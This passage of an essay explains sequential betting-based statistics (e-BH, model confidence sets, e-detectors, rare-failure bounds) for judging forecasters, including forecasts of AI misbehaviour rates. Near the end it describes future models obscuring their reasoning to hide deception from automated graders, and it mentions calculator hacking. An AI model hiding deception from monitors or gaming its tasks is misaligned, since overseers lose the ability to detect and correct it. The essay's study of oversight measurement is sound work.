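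If the list has k names, each unskilled forecaster on it adds 1/k to the false share. Everyone on the list has capital of at least 400/k, so 1/k is at most that forecaster's capital divided by 400. An unskilled forecaster's expected capital is at most 1, so even 20 of them add at most 20/400, or 5%, to the expected false share.

This argument does not require the records to be independent. Wang and Ramdas use the example of a researcher looking for skilled traders, whose results depend on each other in complicated ways because they all trade in the same market. The usual procedure for p-values, on which e-BH is modelled, can fail under some kinds of dependence. However, the 5% guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so a reader who takes only the top name does not have it.

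Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that when a reader watches all the records at once, each bet must be fair given everything in all of them, because the reader can use any record to decide when to stop. Suppose one forecaster covers a town where the weather is always what a neighbouring town had the day before. On its own, the town's weather may look like a series of coin flips. But a reader who also follows the neighbouring town knows tomorrow's result and can stop just before a miss. At a stake of 0.4, a guesser's expected capital at that moment is (1.4 + 1)/2, or 1.2.

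Names can also drop off the list. With two forecasters, e-BH at the 5% level names one alone if its capital is at least 40, or both if each has at least 20. If their capitals are 30 and 15 in March and 15 and 30 in April, the reader can name nobody in either month, but could have named both in April by no longer following the first after March. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that nobody should have to regret collecting more data, and that a reader should therefore be able to use each forecaster's peak capital. They also show that using peaks can break the guarantee, with a counterexample in which two unskilled forecasters produce a false discovery rate of 5.4%, above the 5% limit. Applying an adjuster to each peak restores the guarantee but noticeably reduces power.

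### Which forecasters might be the best?

Someone choosing among many forecasters may have no baseline in mind and just want the best one. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a running shortlist, which contains all the best forecasters at every date with, say, 90% probability. Every forecaster starts on the shortlist. For each one, a bettor plays a separate game for each rival, betting that the rival will score better, and averages the capital from these games. To allow for the number of candidates, the method then averages this figure with those of whichever other forecasters would lower it most. It drops the forecaster when the result reaches 10, the threshold for 90% confidence.

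The method is conservative. In one simulation, 49 forecasters predicted 1,000 outcomes, and only one knew the true probabilities. The shortlist kept that forecaster in all 1,000 repetitions, but still contained an average of 8.4 forecasters at the end. An older method, designed for checking the data only once, produced shorter lists but kept the best forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

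The best of a bad group can stay on the shortlist forever, so the candidates should include a baseline. Arnold and colleagues included one when they compared weekly forecasts of American Covid-19 deaths from June 2020 to March 2024. It centred its forecast on the latest weekly figure, and it outlasted one of the two epidemiological models at all four quantile levels they show. Two forecasts that combined many teams' predictions were never dropped.

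### Forecasts that are missing

The Covid-19 comparison covered only six of the 69 models in the collection. Many of the others had started late, stopped early or missed a lot of weeks. Leaving them out was reasonable because Arnold and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a method, but doing so is risky when judging skill. Suppose 17 of the 20 forecasters gave up after losing nearly everything, and the three who remain have 60, 0 and 0. The survivors' average is 20, which looks significant, but the average for everyone who started is still 3.

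The remedy is for the average to include forecasters who quit, each with the capital they had when they left. This is valid because stopping early is always allowed. It requires a list of everyone who started, which a reader who comes across a single impressive record usually doesn't have. If all the unseen forecasters lost everything, a capital of 60 can reject "none has skill" at the 5% level only if there were at most three forecasters in total.

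Predictions can also be missing from the middle of a record. Questions that the forecaster skipped in advance don't harm the test, but a prediction may have disappeared after its answer was known. It is safest to count such a prediction as a miss. At a stake of 0.4, a capital of 60 falls to 21.6 if two missing predictions are counted this way, and to 13 if three are. A reader can make this correction only if a schedule or registry shows how many predictions were due.

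Missing outcomes are harder to correct for. The conversations that Williams and colleagues used to check their forecasts for OpenAI exclude ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and users who opt out of having their data used to improve the company's models. People may prefer those settings for the requests that matter most. Suppose that 10% of conversations are unseen and that the rest show a misbehaviour 40 times per 100,000 replies. If we assume nothing about the unseen conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 36 to 10,036 per 100,000. For rare behaviour, this worst-case range is too wide to be of much use, so the forecasts have to be limited to conversations that someone can check.

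### When a forecaster's skill lapses

A confidence sequence for the average advantage covers the whole record to date, so early success can hide a recent decline. Suppose a forecaster gets 70% of 100 calls right and then starts guessing. With a stake of 0.4, the capital is typically about 3,700 when the guessing starts, and it stays above 20 for about 60 more calls. After those 60 calls, the overall hit rate is still 62.5%.

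To catch the lapse, a sceptic can bet against the null hypothesis that each call still has at least a 70% chance of being right. If the sceptic suspects that the forecaster is now guessing, a hit multiplies the sceptic's capital by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and a miss multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. But a sceptic who started betting at the first call has lost nearly everything by call 100, and needs about 130 more calls to recover and reach 20 times the starting capital.

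Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by bringing in a new sceptic, with a fresh capital of 1, before every call. An *e-detector* of this kind adds up all their capitals. If $L_n$ is the factor for call n, the total is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0,$$

and an alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen threshold A. The sceptics who began during the good years have little left, but those who arrive around the time of the lapse start with their money intact.

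New money keeps entering the game, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and false alarms will eventually happen. The guarantee instead limits how often they happen. After n calls, the sceptics have brought in a total of n units. While the forecaster still has the stated skill, they cannot expect a profit, so their expected total when the alarm sounds is at most the expected number of calls so far. The total at that moment is at least A, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least A calls. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, add that the chance of a false alarm within the first m calls is at most m/A. With A = 1,000, this chance is at most 10% in the first 100 calls.

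The other measure of a detector is its delay. Ramdas and colleagues report that even when both hit rates are known, the best possible delay is roughly log A divided by the growth rate of the sceptics' capital after the lapse. That gives 79 calls in this example, but the formula is accurate only for very high thresholds. At a threshold of 1,000, the average delay is closer to 40 calls because some of the sceptics already hold a useful sum when the lapse begins.

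Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, looking for an improvement instead of a lapse. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average. They set the threshold at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

A reader can also keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to at most 5% by giving the sceptics smaller and smaller starting sums that add up to no more than 1. The delay before an alarm then grows with the age of the record, because sceptics who start late have very little to bet with. For public forecasters, the version that allows occasional false alarms is usually more useful, as long as people treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

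Often nobody knows the forecaster's initial skill. Saha and Ramdas therefore run a detector against every possible constant level of skill and raise an alarm only when all the detectors have reached the threshold. An alarm shows that no constant level explains the record, but the change may have been an improvement. The method is poor at detecting a very early change, because the record of a forecaster who loses skill after a few forecasts looks much like that of one who never had any.

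A forecaster's performance can also change because its inputs change. Arnold and colleagues followed nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. Eight of them corrected the output of a weather model and were fitted to data up to 2015. The weather service then made three major updates to that model, which changed the inputs to the correction methods while the methods themselves stayed the same. At 55 stations, some methods that had dropped off the shortlist returned towards the end of the period.

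Forecasters of AI behaviour could similarly lose their skill with each new model, and a detector would be slow to show it. If each release counts as one round, a threshold of 20 allows a false alarm every 20 releases on average, or about every four years at the pace of the OpenAI study. A detector also needs failures to work, so it can limit how long people keep trusting a forecaster who has lost the skill, but it cannot warn them before the first release where the forecasts fail.

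### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures would be serious even if they happened only once in 10 million conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day. Yet a sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Suppose a forecaster says a certain failure never happens, and the null hypothesis is that it happens with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per conversation. The most aggressive bet on the forecaster multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − 0.0000001) after each conversation without a failure and loses everything at the first failure. The table shows how much the capital grows over a record with no failures.

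| Conversations without a failure | Capital against "at least 1 in 10 million" | Highest rate not ruled out at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 million | 2.7 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 30 million | 20 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 22,000 | 1 in 33 million |

A million conversations without misbehaviour barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 million from a rate of zero. No better choice of stake would help, because the two hypotheses predict almost the same data. The conversations are also consistent with a rate of 30 in 10 million. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations was designed to find behaviour that occurs at a rate of nearly 300 in 10 million.

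Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and correcting for the bias. If all the failures arise in a known 1% of conversations, the failure rate within that group is 1 in 100,000, and 300,000 clean conversations from it provide as much evidence as 30 million ordinary ones. This holds only if the analyst has identified the right 1%. A clean result cannot confirm that choice, because sampling the wrong conversations would also produce one.

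### Conditions the record never contained

More data would eventually settle questions about rare failures in familiar conditions, but not about what happens in conditions the record does not include. Two hypotheses could make the same predictions for every situation so far and differ only about models that can move money or run for weeks unattended. Both give the existing record the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand more ordinary releases.

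To extrapolate from the record, a reader must assume that whatever is new about the next model does not change how the forecasts relate to the outcomes. One precise version of this assumption treats the next release as a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. Even then, a short record gives limited assurance. After three scored releases, the fourth has a one in four chance of producing the largest error yet, and that chance falls to 5% only after 19 scored releases.

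The assumption is reasonable for small steps, because every forecast relies on something like it, including the forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues also found that shifts in what users asked explained little of their largest errors.

Researchers can also test parts of the assumption before a release. Coding agents are difficult to simulate because they read files and run commands, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. When the imitating model had no special aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the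 50% expected from guessing. The method may therefore extend to some settings beyond ordinary chat, although a simulation that looks real to a judge can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

A strong record is weakest as evidence about new capabilities, where the stakes are highest. New capabilities let a model do things that earlier models could not, and old conversations contain few occasions for doing them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even heavier sampling of dangerous cases would then be insufficient. They also warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden growth in what a model can do. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21 when the simulated setting differed from the real one.

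The measurements could fail along with the forecasts. The automated graders detect deception partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues note that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. If a model hid its deception in the simulation and after release, the forecast and the measured rate would both be low. The bettor would then count the forecast as a success, and the forecaster's capital would grow.

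It is reasonable to extrapolate from a forecaster's record to common behaviour in a model that differs little from the last one, especially if the forecaster has already predicted well after changes of similar size. The record should carry little weight when the model has a new capability, or when a failure could be catastrophic the first time it happens. Testing the new capability directly and limiting its early use would provide better protection than a longer record of successful forecasts of ordinary behaviour.
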